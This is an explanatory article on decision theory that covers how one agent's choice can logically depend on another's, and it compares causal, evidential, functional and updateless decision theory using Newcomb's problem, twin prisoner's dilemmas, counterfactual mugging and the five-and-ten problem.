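# How one agent's behaviour can depend on another's decision, and how agents recognise, communicate and exploit that dependence

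## What does it mean for one agent's behaviour to depend on another's decision?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its available acts. Game theory covers situations where each agent's result also depends on what the others choose. In both fields, agents may try to predict each other's choices, but the usual assumption is that one agent's choice has no bearing on another's unless there is some causal influence between them. This assumption fails in some cases. Two agents may run the same reasoning, or one may have an accurate model of the other. What one does is then correlated with what the other decides, although neither causes the other to do anything. Philosophers have debated since the late 1960s whether an agent should take this correlation into account when it chooses.

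The standard example is a form of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent who plays this game against her psychological twin. They cannot communicate, but both know that they reason in the same way, from the same considerations. The payoffs are in dollars, which stand for whatever the players value.

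| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | Each gets $1,000,000 | Agent gets nothing, twin gets $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | Agent gets $1,001,000, twin gets nothing | Each gets $1,000 |

One way for the agent to reason is to hold her twin's choice fixed. If the twin cooperates, she gets $1,001,000 by defecting and $1,000,000 by cooperating. If the twin defects, she gets $1,000 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting gains her $1,000 either way, and her choice has no causal effect on her twin in the other room, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000.

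The agent can also reason that its twin is thinking the same thoughts and will reach the same conclusion. The two outcomes in which the players act differently therefore will not happen. That leaves $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, so the agent cooperates.

The two reasoners agree on the physical facts but disagree about whether the agent may hold her twin's choice fixed while she imagines changing her own. The answer depends on how the two choices are related.

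### Correlation, cause and logic

Yudkowsky and Soares use calculators to distinguish three relations. The first is mere correlation, as when a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The second is causal dependence, as when a scribe copies down the result shown on the Paris calculator. If the display had shown a different number, she would have written a different number. The third holds between two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe that are both adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who reads 7336 on one can be nearly certain that the other shows 7336 too, because both are computing the same sum, even though no signal passes between them.

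Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the calculators' results in this last case would match even without a common cause. Since any two calculators on Earth share a good deal of history, their example uses two on different sides of the universe, one made by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently.

Their term for the general relation is subjunctive dependence, which holds between two events when one would have been different had the output of a certain computation been different. The scribe's note and the display meet this condition, so causal dependence is a special case. The distant calculators meet it without any causal contact. Their relation is logical dependence, which holds because two systems compute the same function or logically related ones. Levinstein and Soares (2020) build on the same idea in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. They hold that implementations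 of the same mathematical function have identical results for logical reasons, and that an agent should keep those results identical even in situations it only imagines.

Logical dependence extends beyond exact copies. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) considers what follows if a decision program S returns one output instead of another. Another program may call S as a subroutine, or it may contain a different routine that always returns the same output as S, returns only the first bit of that output, or matches S on some inputs but not others. In each case, the output of S determines something about how the other program runs. Errors weaken this connection but don't remove it. For example, a cosmic ray may disrupt one of the computations, or one agent may have only a rough model of another.

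Leslie (1991) coined "quasi-causing" for an agent's use of such a connection. He imagines that his exact double lives in the other half of the universe. If he wants a bird killed there, he need only throw a stone in the right way here. Nothing travels between the halves, and Leslie does not claim otherwise, but he holds that quasi-causing is as good as true causing for making sure something gets done.

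The central difficulty with this definition is that mathematics fixes what a function returns on a given input, so "if it had returned something else" describes an impossibility. Philosophers call such conditionals counterpossibles, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet has a satisfactory account of them.

### Which relations should count in a choice

The main theories of rational choice share a formula. To evaluate an act *a*, the agent considers each possible outcome *o*, multiplies its value by its probability if she does *a*, and adds up the results:

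EU(*a*) = Σ P(if *a*, then *o*) × U(*o*)

The theories differ over the word "if".

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best causal effects. Joyce's *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009) adds that this holds even when the act is a sign of bad things it does not cause. She imagines changing her act and everything causally downstream of it, while holding the rest of the world fixed. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act she would be most glad to learn she had done. She judges how likely an outcome is if she acts by the ordinary conditional probability P(*o* | *a*), which reflects any correlation between act and outcome. Under functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, she should choose the output of her own decision function that would have the best results.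 She imagines changing that output and everything that subjunctively depends on it, while holding the rest fixed.

In the calculator example, a CDT agent counts only the relation between the display and the scribe as dependence. An FDT agent also counts the relation between the distant sums. An EDT agent counts both, as well as the matching colours if one colour is evidence of the other. All three theories lead to the same choice when every correlation between the act and the rest of the world comes from the act's own effects.

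The theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Under EDT, the expected value of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and the expected value of taking both is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so a follower of EDT takes one box. A follower of CDT takes both. She reasons that the contents are already settled, so her choice doesn't change the probability that the million is there, and taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever that probability is. A follower of FDT takes one box because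 she reasons that the predictor has an accurate model of her decision function. When she imagines her function returning "two boxes", she has to imagine the model returning it too.

Defenders of two-boxing answer that the predictor simply rewards irrational people. A predictor could also enrich everyone who picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would take that as an argument for choosing alphabetically. Yudkowsky and Soares find the comparison weak because the alphabetical predictor rewards people for following a particular procedure, whereas Newcomb's predictor considers only which boxes the agent will take, not how she chooses.

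The smoking lesion problem tests whether an agent who takes one box in Newcomb's problem must also act on every other correlation. In this imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. The philosophers Gibbard and Harper observed in 1978 that the problem has the same structure as Newcomb's. If the agent's predisposition is renamed "lesion" and the prediction is renamed "cancer", the same probabilities apply. Given those probabilities, a follower of EDT refrains from smoking, because smoking would be evidence that she will get cancer. A follower of CDT smokes. A follower of FDT also smokes, because the lesion does not compute or model her decision.

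Yudkowsky had earlier devised a test of the difference, in which a follower of CDT is offered two binding contracts. The first commits her to taking a single box and comes into force before the prediction. She will sign it, because it gives her a much better chance of the million. The second commits her to not smoking and comes into force before the cancer spreads. She will decline it, because it would not improve her chance of survival. So even by causal standards, the two problems differ in a way that matters to a decision.

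| | Twin dilemma | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Defect | Take both boxes | Smoke |
| EDT, in its simple form | Cooperate | Take one box | Refrain |
| FDT | Cooperate | Take one box | Smoke |

The claim about EDT needs qualifying because its defenders have a reply. If the lesion works by producing a craving, then an agent who notices the craving already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no further evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the lesion problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers drop it. If everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and the correlation that deters the agent from smoking would not exist. The example illustrates well which relations each theory counts, but it is a poor refutation of EDT.

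### Acts and policies

An agent can choose a single act or a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation she might meet. For twins who observe nothing before they choose, choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. The two differ when another party's behaviour depends on what the agent would do in a situation other than the one she is in.

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, gives the best-known case. Omega, a predictor whom the agent knows to be honest, has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, and Omega asks her for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have paid her $10,000, but only if she is someone who hands over the $100 on tails. There will be no second round. Before the toss, the policy of paying was worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing was worth nothing. Now that the coin has landed, paying costs $100 and brings no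 benefit at all. Followers of CDT and EDT refuse, although, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, they would have seen the value of agreeing if someone had asked them beforehand. (LessWrong is the online forum on which Nesov and Dai published these ideas.)

An updateless agent pays, because it follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its present situation, judged by the beliefs it held then. It can respond to what it observes, since a policy may assign a different act to each observation. But after the coin lands tails, it still includes the heads branch in its calculation.

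Dai uses an urn example to show that such an agent can still learn. The urn holds five red and five white balls, and someone draws them one by one. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it is scored on accuracy. The policy with the best average score, over all the orders in which the balls could come out, is to state the proportion of red balls among those that remain. An agent that revised its beliefs after every draw would state the same probabilities, so ordinary learning is part of the best policy.

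Dai's first version of the theory picked the best output for the one input that the program had received. He later revised it, because two identical agents who receive different inputs sometimes need to give different outputs, and reasoning separately about each input does not guarantee that they will. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the revised rule. Before looking at any input, the program goes through every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs and computes

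EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

where *E* ranges over the ways the world might run and M(*f*, *E*) is the weight that the program gives to *E* if it implements *f*. It keeps the mapping with the highest total, and only then looks up what that mapping prescribes for the input it has received. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise prefer a form of FDT that compares policies.

Many philosophers reject this way of choosing, most firmly when the agent can see what she is giving up. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz discusses a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. He grants that almost everyone who takes one box gets a million dollars, while most who take both get $1,000. He still holds that taking both is rational, because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. Schwarz judges the choice by what it yields to someone already standing in front of the boxes, while Yudkowsky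 and Soares judge it by how well people do if they are disposed to choose that way.

### Predictors and twins

Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the twin dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives a million if and only if the other prisoner leaves the $1,000 alone. Newcomb's agent may also take $1,000, and she too may receive a million that her act cannot affect. The only difference is that her million depends on a prediction of her choice rather than on another prisoner's choice.

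Lewis then weakens the requirements on the prediction. It can come after the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, provided there is some process whose result could support one. The best such process is a replica of the agent in a replica of her predicament, and the most readily available replica is another person facing the same choice, such as the fellow prisoner. He need not be a close replica, because the theories already disagree when the agent thinks the process is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. The Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

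The argument does not settle which choice is right. Lewis would take the $1,000 in both cases, however alike the partners are, because his choice does not affect the other's. Leslie thought Lewis's own points should have persuaded him otherwise. Other critics doubt that the two problems are the same. They argue that a prisoner faces another chooser with a strategic problem like her own, while Newcomb's agent faces something closer to a mechanism.

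That objection points to a real distinction, whether or not it refutes Lewis's thesis. In Newcomb's problem the dependence runs one way. The predictor acts on a model of the agent, while the agent neither has nor needs a comparable model of the predictor's deliberation. Between twins the dependence is mutual, because both acts follow from one function and each player can treat the other's act as varying with her own. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, had already described the dilemma's payoffs as those of a "symmetricized" Newcomb problem. He separately extended Newcomb's assumption of predictability from one player to both, with one as leader and the other as follower, and argued that this offers a resolution of the dilemma.

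Mutual dependence can also rest on the players' beliefs about it. The technical report *Anthropic Decision Theory* describes "self-confirming linkings", beliefs about how agents' decisions are related that become true if the agents hold them. If all the members of a group believe that they will decide alike, and each acts on that belief, they may well do so. Agents can build such links through open promises, which are not needed when a predictor has a hidden model of an agent.

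This dependence raises three questions. The first is how an agent can recognise it. In the thought experiments, the twin is a twin and the predictor is reliable by assumption, but a real agent has to work this out from evidence, and may wrongly infer that two calculators are doing the same sum because both are pink. The second is why it matters whether agents communicate the dependence. A disposition to reward cooperation or refuse threats can influence another party's choice only if that party has some idea that the disposition exists. The third is whether modelling a dependence correctly leaves an agent open to exploitation. Newcomb's predictor decides which act earns the million, and a predictor with other aims could set the terms to its own advantage.

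## How can the dependence be defined when the agent could only ever have chosen one way?

To find out what logically depends on her decision, an agent has to ask what would follow if her decision function returned an output other than the only one it can return. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such counterpossibles the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. An agent following CDT asks only what would happen if she performed a different physical act, which would not contradict arithmetic.

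Ordinary logic doesn't help define the dependence, because anything follows from a contradiction. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that mathematicians accept conditionals such as "if there were a largest prime, there would be a prime larger than it". By that standard, if FDT recommended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. A definition of dependence therefore has to allow some consequences of the impossible supposition and block the rest.

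### Tracing the consequences of an output

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* considers how the output of a decision program, S, affects other programs. The output's computational consequences are its effects on programs that call S. Its logical consequences also include its effects on programs that don't call S but contain a logically related routine. Dai includes the physical world by treating the universe as another program that contains S.

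The agent has a list of programs that it cares about and a utility function U over their execution histories E1, E2, and so on. For each possible output Y it forms a probability distribution P_Y over those histories, and it returns the output with the highest value of

Σ P_Y(E1, E2, …) × U(E1, E2, …)

This allows for dependence between programs that share no code and have no contact. But the result depends entirely on P_Y, and Dai doesn't say how to obtain it. He assigns this to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and calls uncertainty about logic an open problem. In his version of counterfactual mugging, for example, a program called Omega_Predict takes S as an input. The agent must judge whether answering "give $100" makes it more likely that Omega_Predict will return the same answer. A definition of dependence should settle that question, but Dai assumes that the subroutine can settle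 it.

### Setting a node in a graph

FDT has a more explicit structure, which Yudkowsky and Soares borrow from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl represents a causal theory as a probability distribution P over a set of variables, together with a graph G whose arrows show which variables influence which. His *do* operator sets one variable to a chosen value, follows the arrows outwards, recomputes every variable it reaches and leaves the others alone. In CDT, the agent applies the operator to her physical act:

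CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

Here x is what she has observed, OBS and ACT are the variables for her observations and her act, V is the utility of the outcome, and E is the expected value under P. The term argmaxₐ means the act *a* with the highest expected value.

In FDT, the distribution also has variables for the outputs of mathematical functions. One of them might represent the sum 6288 + 1048, with most of its probability on 7336. Another represents the output of the agent's own decision procedure, given its present inputs P, G and x. If N stands for that variable, the rule is

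FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(N = a))

The graph now has to show logical relations as well as causal ones. The observation x no longer appears as a condition, because it helps determine which variable N is. An agent who observed something else would intervene on a different variable. N represents the output of the calculation that uses it. This circularity is harmless because the agent needs a variable for the output but doesn't need to know its value, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build programs that contain accurate representations of themselves.

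In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from N to the agent's act (ACT) and to the prediction, and from the prediction to the opaque box. Setting N therefore changes the chance that the box is full, so an agent who decides by setting N takes one box. A CDT agent sets ACT instead. No arrow leads from ACT to the prediction, so the chance of a full box stays the same and she takes both boxes.

The operator only follows arrows, so it never derives anything absurd from the false statement that N has some other value. It also leaves the smoking lesion unchanged, since no arrow runs from N to the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares regard these hypotheticals as tools for calculation rather than descriptions of another world.

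The weakness is that the graph must already contain the answer. Pearl's methods infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody can run an experiment in which a function returns something it doesn't return. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it isn't clear how to construct the graph, or even whether Pearl's framework is adequate for it, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. They also consider an operator called *true*, but they don't know how to define it. It would take any logical sentence and revise P to represent a scenario in which that sentence holds. For example, it could be used to work out how probable one conjecture about prime numbers, the Riemann hypothesis, would be if another, the twin prime conjecture, were false.

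### Searching for proofs

A program with access to its own source code and its environment's might not need a graph. It could search for proofs of sentences of the form "if I return *a*, my payoff is *u*" and then choose the act with the best payoff. But this "if" is the material conditional of ordinary logic, which is true whenever its first clause is false, and this causes the five-and-ten problem.

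An agent must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Let A be the act that its program returns and U its payoff. If A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 10. The program searches for proofs of sentences of the form

(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)

If it finds a proof of such a sentence in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. If the search ends without one, it takes the $10. This looks safe, because $10 is in fact better. But let Q be the sentence

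(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)

The reasoning then goes as follows.

1. Suppose there is a proof of Q that the search will reach.
2. The agent finds a proof that favours the $5, so its program returns 5.
3. The payoff is then 5, which makes the first half of Q true.
4. Since A = 5, the clause "A = 10" is false, so the second half of Q is true as well, whatever payoff it mentions.
5. So if Q is provable, Q is true. The agent's proof system can establish this for itself, because it has access to the code.
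6. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if Q is provable, then Q" can also prove Q.
7. A proof of Q therefore exists. Provided that the search runs for long enough, the agent finds it and takes the $5.

The step that relies on Löb's theorem is the surprising one. As the science review Inference explains, if the axioms are sound then everything provable is true, so one might expect the system to prove "if this is provable, then it is true" for every sentence. Löb showed that it can do so only for sentences that it can prove anyway. (The theorem also has a benign use, in programs that prove things about each other before they act.)

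The reasoning contains no logical error. The agent does take the $5, so the claim about what happens if it takes the $10 is true only because its condition is false. The correct claim, that taking the $10 pays $10, is also provable, but the agent never acts on it because it first searches for a reason to prefer the $5. It would take the $10 if it searched for a reason to prefer that first.

The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that an agent that looks only for a proof of Q has an arbitrary statement hard-coded into it, and could only take the $5 or run forever. That is a fair objection to such a program, but the one described above considers many pairs of payoffs and takes the $10 by default. According to *pitfalls with proofs*, an agent is vulnerable because it would take a certain act when shown a proof that it will take that act.

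One repair, known as "playing chicken with the universe", is to have the agent take any action it proves it won't take. If its proof system is sound, the agent can then never prove that it will refuse the $10, because such a proof would make it take the $10. This blocks the route to Q through a false first clause, but it adds a rule to the agent's behaviour without explaining what "if" should mean.

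*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suggests comparing modified copies of the agent. Each copy follows the original program until the present decision and then immediately takes one particular act. The agent chooses the act of whichever copy it can prove does best. One copy does take the $10, so a claim about its payoff is no longer vacuous. But that copy is a different program from the agent, and in Newcomb's problem the predictor has modelled the original. The proposal leaves open whether the prediction changes along with the copy.

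### Conditioning on an unfinished calculation

The agent in the five-and-ten problem goes wrong by proving what it will do, but an agent that is still deliberating usually has no such certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares note that mathematicians reason comfortably about the claim that the twin prime conjecture is false, although either that claim or its negation is likely to be a contradiction. An agent could likewise treat the output of its own function as uncertain, like a distant digit of π, and choose the act *a* that maximises E(V | N = a).

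Suppose the agent in the twin dilemma thinks there is a 95% chance that her twin's function will return the same output as hers. Cooperating is then worth 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000, and defecting is worth 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000. She can calculate both values from her view of how the two outputs are correlated, without a graph.

Some functional decision theorists hope to base the theory on conditional probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares do not, because they know of no formal definition of conditional probability that works for false logical sentences. The usual definition of P(B | C) divides the probability of B and C together by the probability of C. This gives no answer when C has probability zero, and an agent who knew enough logic would assign probability zero to every output except the actual one. They raise a similar complaint against EDT, where an agent who starts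 out certain that she will take both boxes cannot evaluate taking one. Schwarz replies that many people have held that such conditional probabilities are defined. Even if he is right, someone still has to say what their values should be when C is a logical falsehood.

Conditioning can also mislead an agent who isn't certain of anything. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If she learned that she had taken the $1, she would infer that she probably had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But taking it without such a reason would leave her $99 worse off. Conditional probability doesn't separate what depends on the choice from what the choice is only evidence of, and FDT needs that distinction to treat predictors differently from lesions.

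### Supposing a different agent

The approaches so far keep the agent's function fixed and work out what would follow if it returned something else. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Agents of that kind are possible, so the supposition leads to nothing absurd.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar variant of their theory, FDT′, and reject it. An agent with decision function *d* considers how well she would do if she implemented each of a set of other functions, then imitates the best. In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor has modelled *d*. If the agent imagines implementing another function while the prediction stays the same, she loses the connection that FDT is supposed to capture. If she imagines that all predictors of *d* predict as if *d* behaved like the other function, she is again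 supposing that *d* returns something it doesn't.

This argument is less effective against Schwarz's proposal. The predictor predicts the choice of whoever will face the boxes. If that had been a different kind of agent, she would have studied that agent and predicted accordingly, which is perfectly possible. The proposal has more trouble with twins. If the agent had been the kind who defects, a twin on the other side of the universe would presumably still have cooperated. To avoid this result, the agent has to also suppose that the two would still be alike, and the proposal gives no reason to suppose so. This doesn't trouble Schwarz, who thinks that defecting against a twin is rational anyway.

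The two suppositions also differ in whose decisions they change. Schwarz imagines a man who is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that it would make his life miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant chance that he would not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none, so he follows FDT and has children. If he supposed only that he was the kind of man who declines, his father's choice would not change. A defender of FDT can say that the father's decision belongs in the calculation for the same reason as a twin's, but then has to accept that the man should have children even though it will make him miserable.

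Schwarz also asks what should stay fixed when the agent supposes that FDT gives a different answer to one problem. If FDT's answers to other problems may change too, she might choose an act in this problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek makes the idea of supposing a different agent more precise. "The agent's decision algorithm" can mean the function she actually runs, or whichever function she runs in the situation she is imagining. A different output is impossible only on the first reading. Kocurek, who favours CDT, argues that the second reading is enough for FDT to recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem. The second reading also suits human beings better, because people rarely know which function describes their decisions.

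The impossible reading matters when an agent is certain that she would be running this function whatever it returned. Kocurek calls this condition Counterfactual Robustness and suggests that a person might satisfy it after years of therapy or a series of invasive brain scans. An artificial agent with access to its own source code might satisfy it more easily, and FDT's advocates had such agents in mind when developing the theory.

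### Choosing the source code

The designer of an agent can ask what would happen if she wrote a different program, and this supposes nothing impossible because she really could write one. Under this approach, a prediction depends on an agent to the extent that the two would stay correlated if the designer freely chose the agent's source code.

Suppose that 99% of brown-eyed people take one box, 99% of blue-eyed people take both, and a predictor uses only eye colour. Someone designing a brown-eyed agent can give it a program that takes both boxes, and the predictor will still fill the opaque box. The correlation fails, so the prediction doesn't depend on the agent's decision. If the predictor instead reads the program and works out what it will do, the designer cannot break the correlation by writing a different program.

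The criterion also covers predictors who have no model of the agent's reasoning. For example, a predictor might fill the opaque box if the agent took one box in more than half of 100 earlier games. A program that makes the same choice every time will get the matching prediction. FDT gives the same result, because the same function produced the earlier choices. But a program that can vary its choices could average nearly $1,000,500 a game by taking one box slightly more than half the time and both boxes otherwise. The prediction depends on the agent's record, and any single choice has little influence on it.

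The timing of the designer's choice also matters, because the criterion relies on the code coming before the prediction. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers a predictor who bases the prediction on the agent's DNA at birth. After the birth, CDT still recommends planning to take both boxes.

A more serious limitation is that the criterion does not cover the distant calculators. If a designer rewrites only one twin's program, the other twin behaves as before and the correlation disappears, yet such twins are the standard example of logical dependence. She could write both programs together, but she would first have to know which programs belong together, which is what the criterion was meant to determine.

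Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, faces the same difficulty. He proposes replacing the agent's function *f* with a similar function *f*′ that actually returns the other output, and making the same replacement in every process linked to *f*. He admits that he has not yet defined this similarity, and he takes the links as given.

He also suggests that the agent set aside some of what she knows about herself, until what remains is consistent with more than one choice. In the five-and-ten problem, she forgets everything about herself except that she takes the $5 with some probability *p* and the $10 with probability 1 − *p*. Every value of *p* describes a possible agent, and the best of them always takes the $10.

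One view is that dependence is relative to what the agent knows. Chris_Leong imagines two people who can each choose A or B. A predictor knows that each will choose A if he hears that the other will choose A, and also if he hears that they will both make the same choice. Someone who hears that the other will choose A can treat that choice as settled, while someone who hears that they will choose alike has to treat it as varying with his own. If each hears a different one of these facts, only the one who hears that they will choose alike will see his decision as linked to the other's, although both choose A in every case.

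### Writing the dependence into the problem

Cooper and colleagues take the dependence as part of the problem's description. The agent chooses a policy π₀, which in their setting is a probability for each available act. The problem also contains some number of "dependants", which may be other agents, predictions, or other parts of the environment. Each dependant *j* has a policy

πⱼ = Fⱼ(π₀)

where Fⱼ is its dependence function. If Fⱼ simply returns the agent's own policy, the dependant behaves as a copy. A predictor who is right 75% of the time fits the same scheme. If the agent takes one box with probability *p*, the chance that the opaque box is full is F(*p*) = 0.25 + 0.5*p*. Always taking one box is then worth $750,000, and always taking both is worth $251,000.

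The function can describe much less regular relationships. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin, Theodora. Theodora has taken a drug that stops her forming memories, and she makes her choice on two separate awakenings. If she defects on either of them, it counts as defection. Dorothea expects Theodora to reason much as she does but to be more indecisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates on each awakening with probability

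F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³

F(*p*) is 1/6 when *p* is 0 and 5/6 when *p* is 1. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects, and 0 if she alone cooperates. Her expected payoff is 3F(*p*)² + 2(1 − *p*). This is about 2.08 whether she always cooperates or always defects, but about 2.19 if she cooperates 88% of the time.

An agent who knows F can calculate the best policy, even when the dependence is partial or uneven. But F does not explain why the dependence holds. Cooper and colleagues treat the dependence as subjective, so Dorothea's F reflects what she can infer about Theodora's policy from her own. The same notation could represent a logical connection or a mere correlation. A follower of EDT and a follower of FDT who disagreed about the smoking lesion would write down different functions.

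In some cases, simulations could explain where F comes from. Dorothea would have her F if, on each awakening, Theodora ran three simulations of her, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. An agent who might be inside a simulation can influence a prediction causally. If Newcomb's agent gives equal credence to being real and being simulated by the predictor, even CDT favours taking one box, by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. However, simulations can reproduce F exactly only if it is a certain type of polynomial, and approximately only if it is continuous. A twin may also reason in the same way as the agent without simulating anyone.

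### Reasoning about the impossible

An agent who is certain which function she runs still has to reason about outputs that the function cannot return. Schwarz doubts that she can do so with coherent probabilities. When she supposes that the function returns such an output, she presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that it does not. She would then be certain of some premises while rejecting what follows from them, which violates the ordinary rules of probability.

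Kocurek answers by separating the logical terms an agent uses from those of the theorist who describes her. An intuitionist logician, for example, may not be certain of "A or not A". A theorist can still describe her beliefs with ordinary probabilities, as long as the theorist's own "or" and "not" keep their classical meanings. In the same way, an agent can suppose something contradictory in her own terms without making the theorist's description incoherent. Kocurek therefore treats a counterpossible supposition as a temporary change in how the agent interprets her words. To evaluate a counterpossible conditional, the agent looks for interpretations that make its "if" clause true and checks whether the rest is also true under them.

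This removes the threat of incoherence, but it doesn't determine what depends on what. There are a vast number of possible interpretations, and Kocurek accepts that the reasonable ones will vary with context. He suggests looking for methods suited to particular applications, and perhaps letting artificial agents learn which graphs serve them best across a range of typical situations. Yudkowsky and Soares also settle for less than a general theory. An FDT agent needs to know only how things such as predictions would change if her function had a different output, and people can already notice, to some extent, when someone is predicting them and take this into account.

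### Which function does a physical system compute?

FDT also assumes there is a fact about which physical systems compute the agent's function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) denies that there is such a fact. If he is right, it is unclear what an FDT agent should hold fixed and what she should let vary.

The essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* takes up his example of two calculators. One is ordinary. The other comes from a foreign land and is identical except that it puts a minus sign in front of results where the ordinary one has none. If the minus sign means the same thing there as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, which is a different function. If people there write positive numbers with a minus sign, it computes the same function in a different notation. The foreign calculator's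 circuits are the same under either interpretation.

One reply is that this example doesn't need a unique answer. Even if the foreign calculator reverses the result, it works out the original sum first, so both displays would change if 2 + 2 came to 5. Logical dependence requires only that the functions be related, so it holds under both descriptions. The reply works because these two descriptions have so much in common, and other pairs of reasonable descriptions might not.

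Defenders of FDT can also accept that the graph is part of the agent's model of the world. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether computations exist as objects in their own right. Decision theorists already allow agents considerable freedom in assigning probabilities, and the choice of graph could be similar. But this is more freedom than EDT or CDT requires, and two followers of FDT with the same evidence might reasonably disagree about whether to cooperate with the same partner.

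The disagreement is likely to be sharpest over near copies. The same essay asks whether an agent's output would make a difference to her brother's, or to that of someone almost exactly like her, in a world where mathematics was different. The comparison with calculators that use different notation doesn't help here, because the agent and her brother or near copy really do compute different functions. She can still estimate how likely her brother is to decide as she does, but that estimate is a conditional probability, and it would be just as high if they were alike for reasons unrelated to how they decide.

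## What tells an agent that another party's behaviour depends on its decision?

An agent may be confident that her brother will decide as she does and still not know whether his decision depends on hers. If she could read the program that produces his decision, she could look for a connection there. Usually she can't, so she has to infer whether there is one from what she knows about him and his past behaviour.

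Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes two ways in which one player's cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma can make the other player's cooperation more likely. The players may be similar, so an argument that persuades one tends to persuade the other, or the other player may be predicting her and cooperate because he expects her to. The two cases call for different evidence, because a similar player doesn't need to know anything about her, while a predictor may reason very differently from her.

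To establish that another party is similar to her, an agent can look for a shared origin or training, or a history of reasoning through other problems in the same way. Two sisters may look and talk alike but treat money very differently, so the similarity that matters is in the reasoning that produces this particular choice.

An agent can judge whether someone is predicting her by looking at his track record and at whether he is gathering information about her. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which an agent is dying in a desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 once they arrive. He cannot enforce the payment, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. The agent has unusually good evidence in this case because she knows that the driver is studying her, what he wants to find out, and what he will do depending on the answer.

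The agent also needs to know how the other party came to act. Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, describes a variant of Newcomb's problem in which someone put money in both boxes without regard to what the agent will do. An FDT agent takes both boxes. She also defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock would "cooperate" whatever she did. But she has a reason to cooperate with the rock if she expects to meet few rocks and many opponents who care how she treats rocks, for example if 90% of her opponents cooperate only with players who would cooperate with a rock.

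### Binding oneself in advance

Correlation alone does not show dependence, because Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem can involve the same probabilities. Yudkowsky's precommitment test distinguishes the two problems by what a follower of CDT would pay for two binding contracts.

The one-box contract raises her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 for it. The contract not to smoke gains her nothing and costs her the $1,000 that smoking is worth to her, so she would pay up to $1,000 to avoid signing it.

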